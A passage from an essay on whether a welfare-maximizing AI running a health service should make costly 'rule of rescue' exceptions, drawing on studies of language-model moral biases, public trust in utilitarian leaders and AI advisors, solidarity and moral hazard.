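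Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)." They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models could not be upheld. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust any single figure for a model's bias. It is also evidence of error in the models' judgments, since no one's welfare depends on how the options are labeled.

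An AI can disagree with people without being wrong. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, running some both with and without extended reasoning. The choice was which of two patients should get a kidney when one had damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. About 68 percent of people gave it to the other patient. The models agreed with people that the drinker was responsible for his drinking, yet reasoning models gave the kidney to the other patient only 9.4 percent of the time, and models without extended reasoning 24.7 percent. Most chose at random instead, and they rated deciding on the basis of past behavior as much more unfair than people did.

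A welfare maximizer has no objection to the models' choices here. The scenario makes the two patients medically equivalent, so choosing either one, even by coin toss, produces the same welfare. Hosseini and colleagues found that models can consistently depart from public opinion, and that more reasoning didn't bring them back to it. A critic of the models would consider this a fault, but it matters to a maximizer only if the public's displeasure has consequences.

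### Sympathy for identified victims

The identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a known person than to people described by statistics, bears directly on rescue. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models from nine companies for it. In the basic experiment, each model had an imaginary $5 and read either a short life story of one named person in need or a description of food shortages affecting millions. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the identified victim and $3.79 to the statistical victims. Relative to the spread of the answers, that gap is about twice the average that an earlier meta-analysis found for people, though a large later replication found no effect in people.

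The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Gift to identified victim | Gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

Much of the sympathy seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The effect was about three times as large in the chatbot version of Llama 3 70B as in the raw version. Cheung and colleagues likewise traced the bias toward inaction to chatbot training by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. Companies reward answers that people like, and people probably like warmth toward a suffering child. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports a related effect. Models rated a person's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on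 a nine-point scale if she had been the victim of a minor harm, a bias generally at least as large as the one people show.

Thinking longer didn't reliably help. When Raiyan told models to reason step by step, their bias toward identified victims nearly tripled, from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. Raiyan suspects that each sympathetic sentence made the next one more sympathetic, but has not yet checked the reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it decided. Explaining the bias to the models beforehand also widened the gap, because they gave as much as before to identified victims and about 18 cents less to statistical ones. The bias disappeared when Raiyan instructed the models to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare.

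This last result is encouraging for a welfare maximizer, which would presumably reason that way without prompting. A $5 gift is also a crude stand-in for a health budget, where the AI would know the cost per QALY. If the bias did persist there, then by Yudkowsky's argument the AI would need a rule to correct it, and the obvious rule for an agent too easily moved by a known victim is a flat cost limit. The clearest evidence of a humanlike bias in models therefore counts against a rescue exception.

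### One disposition, thousands of cases

An AI can easily reduce some of these errors. It can put the same case to itself in 20 different wordings and act only if the answers agree. This would catch many mistakes that depend on phrasing, but not those common to all 20 answers, and copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes.

If 1,000 officials each make one rescue decision, with the payoffs of the invented example and an independent 5 percent chance of error, about 50 decisions go wrong and the total is roughly 8,500 units. If one model makes all 1,000 decisions, with a 5 percent chance of a flaw that spoils every one, the total is either 10,000 units or a loss of 20,000. The expected total is still 8,500, so a maximizer that considered only the rescues would be indifferent between the two arrangements. But public trust may not fall in proportion to the number of mistakes. People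 might attribute 50 scattered errors to bad luck, but they would probably not do so with 1,000 identical ones. However, engineers who discover a flaw in the model can correct it everywhere at once, which isn't possible with the separate mistakes of 1,000 officials.

A model that makes an exception in one case will also tend to make it wherever a copy of it meets a similar case. When Smart complained about rule worship, he assumed that a person could break a good rule once, for a good reason, and go back to following it. Rescuing the £1.8 million miner once loses 90 QALYs on net, and 1,000 such rescues lose 90,000. Refusals are repeated in the same way. So even an AI that judges every case on its merits is in effect choosing a policy, and it has to count the consequences of the whole policy. This is closer to Hare's critical thinking than to an official's one-off decision. The policy need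 not be simple, however, and scale does not make it more likely to include a rescue exception.

Some models behave less uniformly. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked two models 1,000 times each whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 percent of the time and no 30.7 percent, and mostly avoided the question otherwise. A health service using a model like that would treat identical patients differently by chance. The other model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2 percent of the time. When asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, o1-mini approved in 40 percent of its answers and GPT-4o in none.

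Replacing one model with another can therefore change a policy abruptly. In the kidney study, most configurations opted for a random choice in nearly every response, but Llama-4-Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient with healthy habits and never opted for a random choice. People were divided, with about 29 percent preferring a random choice, so a change of staff at a transplant center would probably alter its decisions only slightly. A center that relied on a model could reverse its practice by switching to a cheaper supplier.

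## Whether refusing a rescue lowers public trust

Suppose an AI refuses the £1.8 million rescue of the trapped miner, and the evening news reports it. The refusal would reduce welfare through lost trust only if viewers concluded something bad about the AI, perhaps that it is callous or unpredictable. They would then have to expect worse treatment for themselves and act on that expectation, for instance by skipping check-ups or ignoring health warnings, and someone would have to be worse off as a result.

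A refusal may change the behavior of only a small share of the people who could hear about it. Suppose 60 percent of a million people hear of the refusal, 30 percent of those think worse of the AI, 20 percent of those expect worse care for themselves, and 5 percent of those change what they do. The refusal has then altered the behavior of 1,800 people. These percentages are invented, and the effect could be large or negligible depending on what those people stop doing. Psychologists have studied closely what people infer from utilitarian decisions, and a fair amount of research links trust to compliance. It is harder to document that people who think badly of an agent also expect worse treatment from it.

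### Utilitarian leaders in the pandemic

The broadest evidence on what people infer comes from *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto et al., 2021), which reports responses from 23,929 people in 22 countries, collected during the coronavirus pandemic between 26 November and 22 December 2020. The paper distinguishes two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm or sacrifice some people for a greater total good. Impartial beneficence is the willingness to help whoever benefits most, without favoring people close to oneself. Philosophers who accept one usually accept the other, but among ordinary people the two are only weakly related.

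Participants read statements attributed to leaders on five dilemmas. Three concerned instrumental harm: whether to give scarce ventilators to younger and healthier patients, whether to consider easing a lockdown, and whether to make people carry tracing devices. The other two concerned impartial beneficence: whether domestically made medicine and protective equipment should go to fellow citizens first or wherever they would do the most good. On ventilators, the utilitarian leader wanted to treat the patients with the best chance of a long and healthy life. The opposing leader replied that "we cannot abandon our most vulnerable in an effort to save more lives."

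Participants then rated how trustworthy the leader was and how far they would trust the same person's advice on other issues. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, from the 17,591 people who passed a comprehension check:

| Type of dilemma | Utilitarian leader | Non-utilitarian leader |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 |

The averages already allow for participants' own views on each policy, so the gaps reflect more than simple disagreement.

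The researchers also tested whether people would act on these impressions. They had collected $87.89 for UNICEF from 100 American donors, and they asked participants to vote for a leader to control such a donation. The leader could keep some of the money. Among the 12,638 participants who understood the task, 28 percent chose the utilitarian leader in dilemmas about instrumental harm and 60 percent did in dilemmas about impartial beneficence. In the ventilator dilemma, 14.9 percent did, the lowest share for any of the five dilemmas.

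The evidence from the vote is a little weaker than the evidence from the ratings. After adjustment for participants' own policy preferences and backgrounds, the estimated shares were 21 and 50 percent, so the impartial leader no longer had an advantage. In a second analysis, also planned in advance, the difference was 18 percentage points instead of about 30 and was not statistically significant at the corrected threshold. Further models all found an effect in the same direction, so we can be fairly confident of its direction but not its size. The pattern appeared in all 22 countries. In the ratings, it was weakest in Israel, South Korea and China and strongest in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Norway.

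The vote matters most to the indirect argument, because people treated a leader's view about who should get a ventilator as evidence of whether he would steal from UNICEF, which is an unrelated question. If they judge an AI in the same way, refusing a rescue could make them doubt its advice about vaccines.

People may also react before the agent has refused anyone. Everett and colleagues mention that Italian leaders were intensely criticized merely for suggesting that younger and healthier patients should have priority for ventilators. A published cost limit could provoke the same reaction before any miner is trapped. But the leaders in the experiment were anonymous, and participants knew only one of their opinions. A health service has a long record with its patients, and many of them would weigh one refusal against years of decent care.

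### Advice from a machine

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in Britain to compare human and AI advisors who gave identical moral advice. In the first study, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas. In one, a victim's death was the means of saving others, as when a father smothers his crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone on a damaged submarine diverts oxygen from one unconscious person to a level with more people. The advisor either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it on the ground that killing is wrong.

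Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to take their advice on other issues and put more blame on anyone who followed it. They trusted utilitarian advisors less in the means cases but more in the side-effect cases. This difference was largely due to participants' own opinions, since 70 percent favored the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and only 42 percent in the means cases. Once participants' agreement with the advice was controlled for, they trusted the utilitarian advisors slightly less in both types of case.

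A welfare maximizer should use the figures before that correction to predict how much a refusal will lower trust. Someone who avoids the hospital because she disagrees with its decision gets just as ill as someone who avoids it because she thinks its managers are bad people. The corrected figures roughly indicate how much distrust would remain if the agent could persuade everyone that it was right. They therefore help it judge whether a good explanation might protect trust with less loss of welfare than a rescue exception. In this study, agreement influenced trust much more than the type of advice did, so successful persuasion would help a good deal.

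Public trust supports a rescue exception only if people would trust an AI more after it carried out a rescue than after it refused one, so low trust in AI is not enough by itself. If people would distrust the AI either way, giving up welfare to carry out the rescue would gain it very little trust. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found something like this for a runaway trolley, where participants blamed AI agents more than humans regardless of what the agents did. In the footbridge case, however, participants' judgments depended on the action rather than on whether the agent was a human or an AI.

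The evidence is mixed on whether a utilitarian decision lowers trust in an AI more than in a person. In their second study, with 1,030 people, Myers and Everett asked how surprising the advice was. Participants expected AI advisors to be utilitarian and human advisors not to be, and they trusted advisors less when the advice surprised them. After the correction for agreement, endorsing instrumental harm lowered trust in human advisors more than in AI ones. People might therefore be more shocked by a minister who leaves a miner underground than by an AI that does the same. But *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that the preference for human advisors over AI was strongest when the advice was utilitarian. That result probably deserves more weight than a modest difference found in one country, because its sample was wider.

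People may dislike machines partly because they expect them to be utilitarian. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, one participant complained of a robot advisor, "He only sees the end goal." An AI with this reputation has lost some trust before it refuses anyone a rescue, so it has less trust to lose when it does.

People may initially trust very capable systems more. In nine studies with 3,895 people, Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), found that people who read about a more intelligent AI trusted it more and expected it to understand morality better and care more about human welfare. Their belief that the AI was morally motivated predicted their trust better than their belief that it was morally competent. A highly intelligent AI could therefore have more trust to lose by refusing a rescue, especially if the refusal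 convinced people that it did not care. But none of the studies involved a refusal, and people might equally assume that such an intelligent machine had a good reason.

Reporters covering a refusal would also ask who wrote the AI's spending rule, and attention to the people behind a system may affect how the public judges it. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 Americans about a runaway train carrying four miners, where switching tracks would save them but kill another miner. About 79 percent said that a repair robot should switch the train, and 73 percent said so of a human repairman, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure for the robot dropped to 68 percent when the story mentioned that the company's engineers had programmed it. Among people asked to judge the engineers, 65 percent said the engineers should program the robot to switch the train.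 The public may therefore judge a real AI more strictly than study participants judge an AI advisor whose makers are not mentioned. However, Chen and Xie measured moral approval rather than trust.

### Predictability

People may distrust a maximizer because they can't foresee what it will do, even if they don't think it is cruel. Myers and Everett review several experiments on this. Turpin and colleagues (2021) found that people saw utilitarians as less predictable and less moral than those who followed moral rules, and that the difference disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians seem predictable. Walker and colleagues (2021) found that people even preferred predictable wrongdoers to unpredictable ones. But in an earlier experiment by Everett and two colleagues, participants trusted someone who would break a rule out of respect for another person's wishes more than someone who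 kept the rule whatever the harm.

Myers and Everett tested consistency directly in their last two studies. In the larger one, 377 people read about an armed man who orders James to kill one colleague at random, or else a bomb will kill the other five. One variation replaced James with Julie, which should make no moral difference, and another had the bomb threaten about 1,000 people instead of five. Participants compared four advisors. One always rejected the killing and one always recommended it. A third recommended it only when 1,000 lives were at stake, and the fourth changed recommendation only when Julie replaced James.

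Participants most trusted the advisor who always rejected the killing and least trusted the one swayed by Julie's name. They trusted the other two about equally, although one always recommended killing and the other changed her mind for a sensible reason. Consistency therefore helped, but participants still trusted the consistent utilitarian less than the consistent non-utilitarian. Nearly half picked the consistent utilitarian as the advisor most likely to be an AI.

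A flat cost limit is about as predictable as a spending rule can be, so publishing one should remove any distrust caused by uncertainty. The results are less encouraging for an agent that carries out cheap rescues and declines ruinously expensive ones, because it changes its answer when the numbers change, as the advisor did at 1,000 lives. If people judge the agent similarly, they may trust its exception less than an unconditional promise of rescue, and possibly no more than the flat limit. The agent could gain more trust by announcing its threshold beforehand, which the advisor in the experiment had no chance to do.

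### Harm or impartiality

Leaders lost trust by accepting instrumental harm and gained some by being impartial. The effect of refusing a rescue on public trust therefore depends largely on whether people see the refusal as accepting instrumental harm or as being impartial.

Leaving the miner underground is not instrumental harm, because the agent does not use his death to achieve anything. The £1.8 million would help other patients just as much if he dug himself out. His death is a side effect of the agent's inaction. But the leader who favored younger patients for ventilators wasn't using anyone's death either, and he did worse than any other leader. People seem to react to abandonment whether or not the victim serves as a means, and a miner whose rescuers have gone home has plainly been abandoned.

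The ventilator and miner cases differ, however, in which side treats people equally. The utilitarian leader ranked patients by age and health, while his opponent promised everyone equal access. In the miner's case, the maximizer applies one limit to everybody, and the defender of rescue wants an exception. Some of the people who rejected the ventilator policy because it was unequal might dislike the exception for the same reason. Chen and Xie cite a study by Kneer and Viehoff (2025) in which people sharing out scarce resources wanted fairness to come before total welfare more often when the decision-maker was an AI than when it was a human. It is hard to tell which side that preference would help here, since both the miner's family and the other patients could appeal to fairness.

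The refusal also looks a lot like impartial beneficence. The agent helps those who benefit most and gives no extra weight to a man because the public has seen his face. Leaders who reasoned this way about medicine and protective equipment gained trust. But those leaders refused to favor their own country, whereas the miner and the patients who would lose their care are usually citizens of the same country.

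The closest parallel is a dilemma from Myers and Everett's second study. A man who has saved money for charity can give it to a malaria fund, which would save many unidentified children, or help buy a guide dog for one child at his son's school. Participants leaned toward the guide dog. They trusted the utilitarian advisor less across this dilemma and another, about whether to volunteer to build houses or keep a lonely mother company. The difference vanished once the researchers controlled for agreement, so people apparently thought the advisor was wrong without thinking worse of his character.

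The parallel is loose, because the schoolchild isn't in danger and the advisor who favored her cited her closeness to the man's family, not the fact that she was identified. The man is also spending his own savings. People expect more impartiality from public officials, and in an earlier experiment by Everett and colleagues (2018), participants thought that someone who put the greater good before special obligations would make a worse friend but a better political leader. An AI running a health service has a role much more like a leader's.

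| Dilemmas | Who goes without under the utilitarian choice | Trust in the utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilators | Older and sicker patients | Much lower |
| Medicine and protective equipment | Fellow citizens | Somewhat higher |
| Submarine oxygen and a similar case with poisonous gas | One person, as a side effect | Higher, but slightly lower after controlling for agreement |
| Donation and volunteering | A schoolchild or a lonely mother | Lower, but no different after controlling for agreement |

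None of these dilemmas involves a public institution choosing between one known person in danger and a larger number of unknown people. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could tell participants that a leader or an AI had refused a costly rescue, vary whether the story named the victim, and then ask how much they would trust the same agent on something unrelated.

The pandemic ratings allow a rough estimate of how many people would have to see a refused rescue as harm for average trust to fall. The utilitarian leader lost 1.60 points when people saw instrumental harm and gained 0.53 when they saw impartial beneficence. Suppose a fraction *p* of the public sees a refused rescue as harm and everyone else sees it as impartiality, with effects of the same size. Average trust then falls if 1.60*p* > 0.53(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about one-quarter. The argument from trust could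 therefore hold even if only a minority saw harm, provided that their trust affects their behavior as much as other people's does.

An agent may influence that fraction by how it explains itself. It could say that one man must be sacrificed for the greater good, or that each of the patients who need the money matters as much as he does. Tone may matter too. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao in which 447 people in China talked with a chatbot before it gave advice on a dilemma. When lives were at stake, participants credited a formal, logical chatbot with more moral agency and emotion than a warm one, particularly when it recommended the utilitarian trade-off. Warmth helped when the stakes were low. Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to a chatbot that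 accepted harm to one person to save others than to one that refused, and they may have done so because they heard concern for the people it was trying to save.

### How much it matters that the victim is known

The argument from trust also assumes that people react more strongly when an agent fails a known person, which is something like the identifiable victim effect. The best-known evidence for the effect is an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007). They paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then gave them a letter asking for donations to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave $2.38 on average, people who read statistics about millions in need gave $1.14, and people who read both gave $1.43.

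Later research has found a much smaller effect. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and the help people offered, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was clearer for a single child shown in a photograph, living in poverty and not to blame for it. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found practically no difference between responses to Rokia and responses to the statistics.

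So identification alone is unlikely to cause a large loss of trust. But the public might still not forgive a refusal at a mine, because a television audience may have followed the miner for weeks, while a donor who gives Rokia nothing has seen only one letter. The miner's case also has the other features of a paradigm rescue, such as imminent death and the prospect of full recovery. And donations are an indirect measure, since someone might give no more to a known victim than to an unknown one and still be furious with an official who left the known victim to die.

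The results suggest that a health service that turns down an expensive cancer drug for a group of patients will usually provoke a much weaker public reaction than one that abandons a single child whose picture is in every newspaper. If rescue exceptions protect trust at all, they probably do so in a few famous cases, and a maximizer that extended them to every costly treatment for the dying would spend much more for little extra trust.

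### From distrust to worse health

People who trust health authorities tend to follow their advice. Everett and colleagues cite research from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic that found that people who said they trusted medical organizations were more likely to report taking protective measures, and that trust also predicted vaccination. Studies from several countries during the coronavirus pandemic found similar links between trust in scientists, doctors or the government and reported compliance.

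Most of this evidence is correlational. Careful people may be more likely both to trust doctors and to wash their hands, without one causing the other. The studies also compare people with more trust to people with less, while the indirect argument is about what happens when a single event lowers a given person's trust. Someone who has trusted her doctor for 20 years may complain bitterly about the refusal to rescue the miner and still get vaccinated.

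People's stated trust in AI is an especially poor guide to how they act. In the study of 12 countries, participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones but still shifted their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how far AI and human advisors changed people's moral decisions. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 57 percent of participants preferred GPT-4's advice on readers' dilemmas to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. A drop in an AI's ratings might therefore lead to a much smaller drop in how often people rely on it.

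It also matters which AI systems people come to distrust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context. People angry at a rescue service's AI might also come to distrust an unrelated program that reads X-rays, or they might distrust only the rescue system.

The people who most need rescuing are the least likely to change their behavior when they lose trust in rescuers. A yachtsman clinging to an upturned hull will switch on his distress beacon even if the coastguard left someone else to drown last month. Before he set sail, distrust might have led him to buy a better life raft or stay at home. Those precautions could save lives, so a loss of trust in rescue does not always reduce welfare. Lost trust is more likely to do harm in everyday services that people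 can avoid, such as screening and vaccination, or that depend on honesty. A patient may hide a bad habit if she thinks the system will use it to refuse her care.

The clearest evidence that an institution can do serious harm by betraying trust comes from Tuskegee, Alabama. For 40 years, the United States Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them, even after penicillin had become standard. The press exposed the study in 1972. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) estimated that older Black men then saw doctors less often, and that life expectancy at age 45 for Black men fell by up to 1.5 years. If that is right, a known betrayal can lead people to avoid doctors and die earlier on a very large scale. But the Public Health Service lied to its patients, chose them by race and denied them a cheap and effective drug.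 A health service that openly declines a £1.8 million rescue to pay for other people's treatment does none of these things, so we can't assume that its patients would respond in the same way.

Favoring particular patients can damage trust too. In 2012, German investigators found that transplant doctors had falsified records to move their own patients up the waiting list. The number of deceased organ donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. Donations had already fallen slightly before the scandal, and the public may have objected more to the fraud than to the favoritism. The case is still relevant because the doctors broke a general rule to save people they knew.

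## Reassurance, solidarity and the willingness to cooperate

Refusing a rescue may lower public trust, and a successful rescue may help people who will never be in danger themselves. Someone who watches a crew bring a miner to the surface may feel safer, closer to her neighbors, or more willing to take a dangerous job. A welfare maximizer has to add these benefits to the 30 years of life the miner would gain before it judges the rescue wasteful.

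### The belief that one's community values life

Richardson and McKie based their utilitarian defense of rescue on the benefit people get from believing that their community values life, and argued that the usual ways of measuring QALYs miss this benefit. In a standard gamble, researchers ask someone what risk of death she would accept for a cure, and in a time trade-off they ask how many years of life she would give up for one. Both questions concern her own health, so neither measures what she gains from the rescue of a stranger. Richardson and McKie proposed adding a person trade-off, in which people say how many patients would have to be helped in one way to equal the value of helping one patient in another.

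A maximizer should be careful in interpreting the answers. If a woman says that saving one trapped miner matters as much as preventing five road deaths, she may be reporting how reassured she would feel. But she may also be saying what she thinks is right, and her opinion adds nothing to anyone's welfare.

Reassurance could outweigh a rescue's health losses even if each person gained very little. The £1.8 million rescue loses 90 QALYs on net, or about 47 seconds of healthy life per person in a country of 60 million. Seeing the rescue succeed on the evening news could plausibly be worth that much to each person, but no survey could detect so small an effect. Small losses of reassurance could add up in the same way, since patients may feel less secure when they learn that the drilling delayed their operations. Each additional rescue probably also reassures people less. Where lifeboats and ambulances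 already come when people call them, one more rescue will change few people's beliefs.

People pay for reassurance. NZSAR (2023), New Zealand's search and rescue body, reported that reassuring family was among the main reasons for carrying a rescue beacon, which costs around NZ$500. But a beacon also makes help more likely to arrive, so beacon sales are little evidence of how much people value living in a community that cares.

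Richardson and McKie also objected that the rule is unfair to people whom nobody can identify. They thought utilitarians could strengthen their case by separating rescues that the public demands only because of media coverage from rescues that it would demand anyway. In their view, passing over anonymous people is more objectionable when the media have manufactured the demand. A strict maximizer would see coverage differently, because it counts unfairness only when unfairness makes people worse off. A rescue reassures people only if they hear about it, so media coverage of a mine accident strengthens the case for drilling.

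### Solidarity with the people underground

In *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, Marcel Verweij (2015) looked for a defense of the rule that did not depend on sympathy. He began with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the view that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares individuals' complaints one at a time and does not let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. The theory therefore seems to favor a patient who will die without an expensive treatment over thousands of people who would each lose a little safety.

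Suppose that a prevention program would save five of 100,000 people. Before it starts, each person's only complaint against forgoing it is the loss of a 1 in 20,000 chance of being saved, which is negligible compared with the patient's complaint. But without the program five of them will die, and each of those five has the same complaint as the patient. Scanlon allows numbers to count when complaints are equally strong, so the five outweigh the one. Nobody needs to know who the five are, because contractualism is based on the reasons that anyone in their position would have.

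A defender of rescue could try to exclude these later complaints. If contractualists admit them, they seem to have to ban air travel, since a person killed on the ground by a falling plane has a stronger complaint than anyone who merely misses a holiday. Verweij agrees that a ban would be absurd, because flying's benefits to very many people outweigh a remote risk of death, but Scanlon's theory forbids adding up benefits this way. A contractualist might answer that each person gains more from air travel than they risk, but some people are too poor to fly and bear only the risk. Verweij concludes that contractualism offers no convincing support for the rule of rescue.

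He finds better support in what a rescue means to a group, and he distinguishes two kinds of solidarity. Rational solidarity is cooperation for a common interest, as in a mutual insurance scheme, where everyone shares the costs because everyone may need the help. Constitutive solidarity requires an existing or emerging sense of community, in which people give meaning to their life together by sharing one another's burdens. A miner who supports rescuing other miners because he could be next shows rational solidarity. A schoolteacher in the same town who will never go underground, but feels the cave-in as a threat to the whole town, shows constitutive solidarity.

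Verweij values constitutive solidarity both for its effects, because social cohesion promotes well-being, and for itself, as part of what makes a group a community. A welfare maximizer can count the effects, but it can count solidarity's value in itself only if belonging to a community makes people's lives go better. The effects could be large in a small town. The 90 QALYs, spread over 3,000 residents, come to about 11 days of healthy life each, and people who have watched their government leave a neighbor to die could easily lose that much. Verweij says that a mining village would disintegrate if the state abandoned its miners in favor of cheaper prevention, but he gives no evidence for this, and mining towns have survived worse.

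He also observes that giving up on a trapped miner to save money threatens a community, but that the community would not break down merely because the miner died before anyone could reach him. If that is right, a serious rescue attempt may produce most of the solidarity even when it fails, and a maximizer could sometimes get the benefit by searching up to a fixed spending limit. It would have to keep to that limit despite the town's anger when the money ran out.

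Verweij would keep this argument out of decisions about drugs. It depends on a story that ties the victims to the community's identity. Mining towns have such a story because their history and economy revolve around the mine. Patients with a rare metabolic disease may attract plenty of sympathy, but their neighbors seldom experience the disease as an attack on the town. He also regards solidarity as dangerous in a health service because it favors people the group considers its own. A popular man from an old local family might get a treatment that a recent arrival would not. In his view, public health care is already a form of solidarity, and patients within it should compete on fair terms.

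Cookson, Tsuchiya and McCabe (2008), in *Public health care resource allocation and the rule of rescue*, are a little more permissive. They think policymakers should allow exceptional departures from cost-effectiveness in clinical decisions about identified individuals, but they doubt that national policy should exempt any one group of unidentified patients at everyone else's expense. On either view, the miner has a much stronger claim to a rescue exception than the makers of a new cancer drug.

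### Dangerous work

Rational solidarity can also make people more willing to cooperate. A pilot or a lifeboat volunteer may accept a risk partly because she expects someone to rescue her, and other people benefit from her work. Armed forces often appeal to this idea. Armed Forces Press' *Leave No One Behind* (2026) warns that American aviators and special operations troops, who volunteer for those roles, could stop volunteering if the military did not do everything possible to recover them.

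The United States spends a great deal to keep the promise. In April 2026 the two crew members of an F-15E ejected over Iran. A force of 21 aircraft went in for the pilot within hours, but the weapons officer hid for about two days before a second force got him out. Cox and Losey (2026), in *We’ll Bring You Home*, put the aircraft lost in the second rescue at $300 million or more. At the British displacement rate, that would buy about 15,000 QALYs, though the Pentagon is very unlikely to have spent the money on hospitals.

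How much the military put into rescuing the two men is poor evidence of how the promise of rescue affects morale, because the military had other reasons to rescue them. Scott O'Grady, a pilot who evaded Serb forces for six days in 1995 before Marines rescued him, told Cox and Losey that downed aircrew become political pawns. A retired rescue officer suggested to them that the war might have gone differently if Iran had captured the two men. Whitcomb observes in *Combat Search and Rescue* that the military seems to put more effort into rescue in wars to which the country is less committed, which fits a political explanation. If rescue mainly kept people willing to fight, one might expect the most effort in the wars that mattered most.

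Numbers on morale are scarce. Task & Purpose's *The big problem facing Air Force combat search and rescue* reports that enemy forces shot down roughly 3,000 Air Force aviators over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. Crews rescued about 41 percent, around 10 percent became prisoners, and the rest died or went missing. An aviator who reached the ground alive therefore had about a four-in-five chance of rescue, but the article says it is difficult to quantify how knowing this affected morale. Some of the effect may come after the crash, since O'Grady counted trust that others would come for him among the things a person needs to hold out.

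The most careful figures concern a promise to wounded American troops in Afghanistan. In June 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that helicopters get the critically injured to treatment within 60 minutes of the call, half the previous target. Kotwal, Howard and colleagues (2015) write in *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality* that he did so partly for morale and out of moral obligation. The median journey fell from 90 minutes to 43. By extending the earlier trend in death rates, they estimated that the change saved 359 lives. The true number could be much smaller, because death rates were already falling before the order and the actual rate was only just outside the prediction's margin of error.

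Kotwal and colleagues measured deaths and injuries, not morale, so their study doesn't show whether troops fought or enlisted more willingly. It does suggest that a promise made for the sake of morale can save enough lives to justify itself, in which case a maximizer would keep it without making an exception. Gates was also paying for helicopter cover for troops who had not yet been wounded, which is closer to preparing for statistical casualties than to saving a known man no matter what it takes.

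People who highly value a promise of rescue could pay for it themselves. Ten thousand miners contributing £180 a year each could fund one £1.8 million rescue every year without taking money from hospital patients. Employers might contribute too, since workers who expect rescue should accept lower wages. If well-informed miners would rather keep the £180, a maximizer has some reason to doubt that the reassurance is worth its price. However, this test understates how much poor workers value rescue, because £180 is a lot of money to them, and it leaves out what the schoolteacher gains.

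### When a promise of rescue encourages risk

Economists speak of moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. If a rescue service halves the share of climbers in trouble who die, deaths fall only if the number who get into trouble less than doubles. Clark and Lee (1997) argued in *Too Safe to Be Safe* that rescues on Mount McKinley in Alaska could lead to more deaths than they prevented. A rescue service may look like a success until climbers have had time to adjust to it.

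A much larger test came in the central Mediterranean in October 2013, when Italy responded to several shipwrecks by starting Mare Nostrum, a big search and rescue operation for migrants crossing from North Africa. In *Migrants at Sea*, Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2022) compared daily police records of crossings with wave heights. They found that when rescue ships patrolled widely, smugglers sent more people out in bad weather, and eventually moved them from wooden boats to inflatable ones that were three to four times cheaper and about 20 times more dangerous. They concluded that the operations increased total deaths, but thought migrants as a whole were almost certainly better off because many more could afford the journey.

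By contrast, Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, found no evidence that rescues increased the number of attempted crossings. They predicted attempts from wars, commodity prices, exchange rates and other causes that rescue ships could not have influenced. The actual number stayed close to the prediction both during Mare Nostrum and while charities ran the rescues. The recorded death rate per attempt was also lower in the rescue years, although many deaths at sea go unrecorded.

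The two studies disagree more about how many people cross than about which boats smugglers use, since a smuggler can switch to rafts without carrying more people. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues also note that Mare Nostrum destroyed many of the smugglers' wooden boats, which would have pushed them toward rafts even if they had never counted on rescue. *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea* reports that the chance of a successful crossing affects both the number of attempts and the size of the boats. Smugglers probably respond to the odds of rescue, but how strongly is uncertain.

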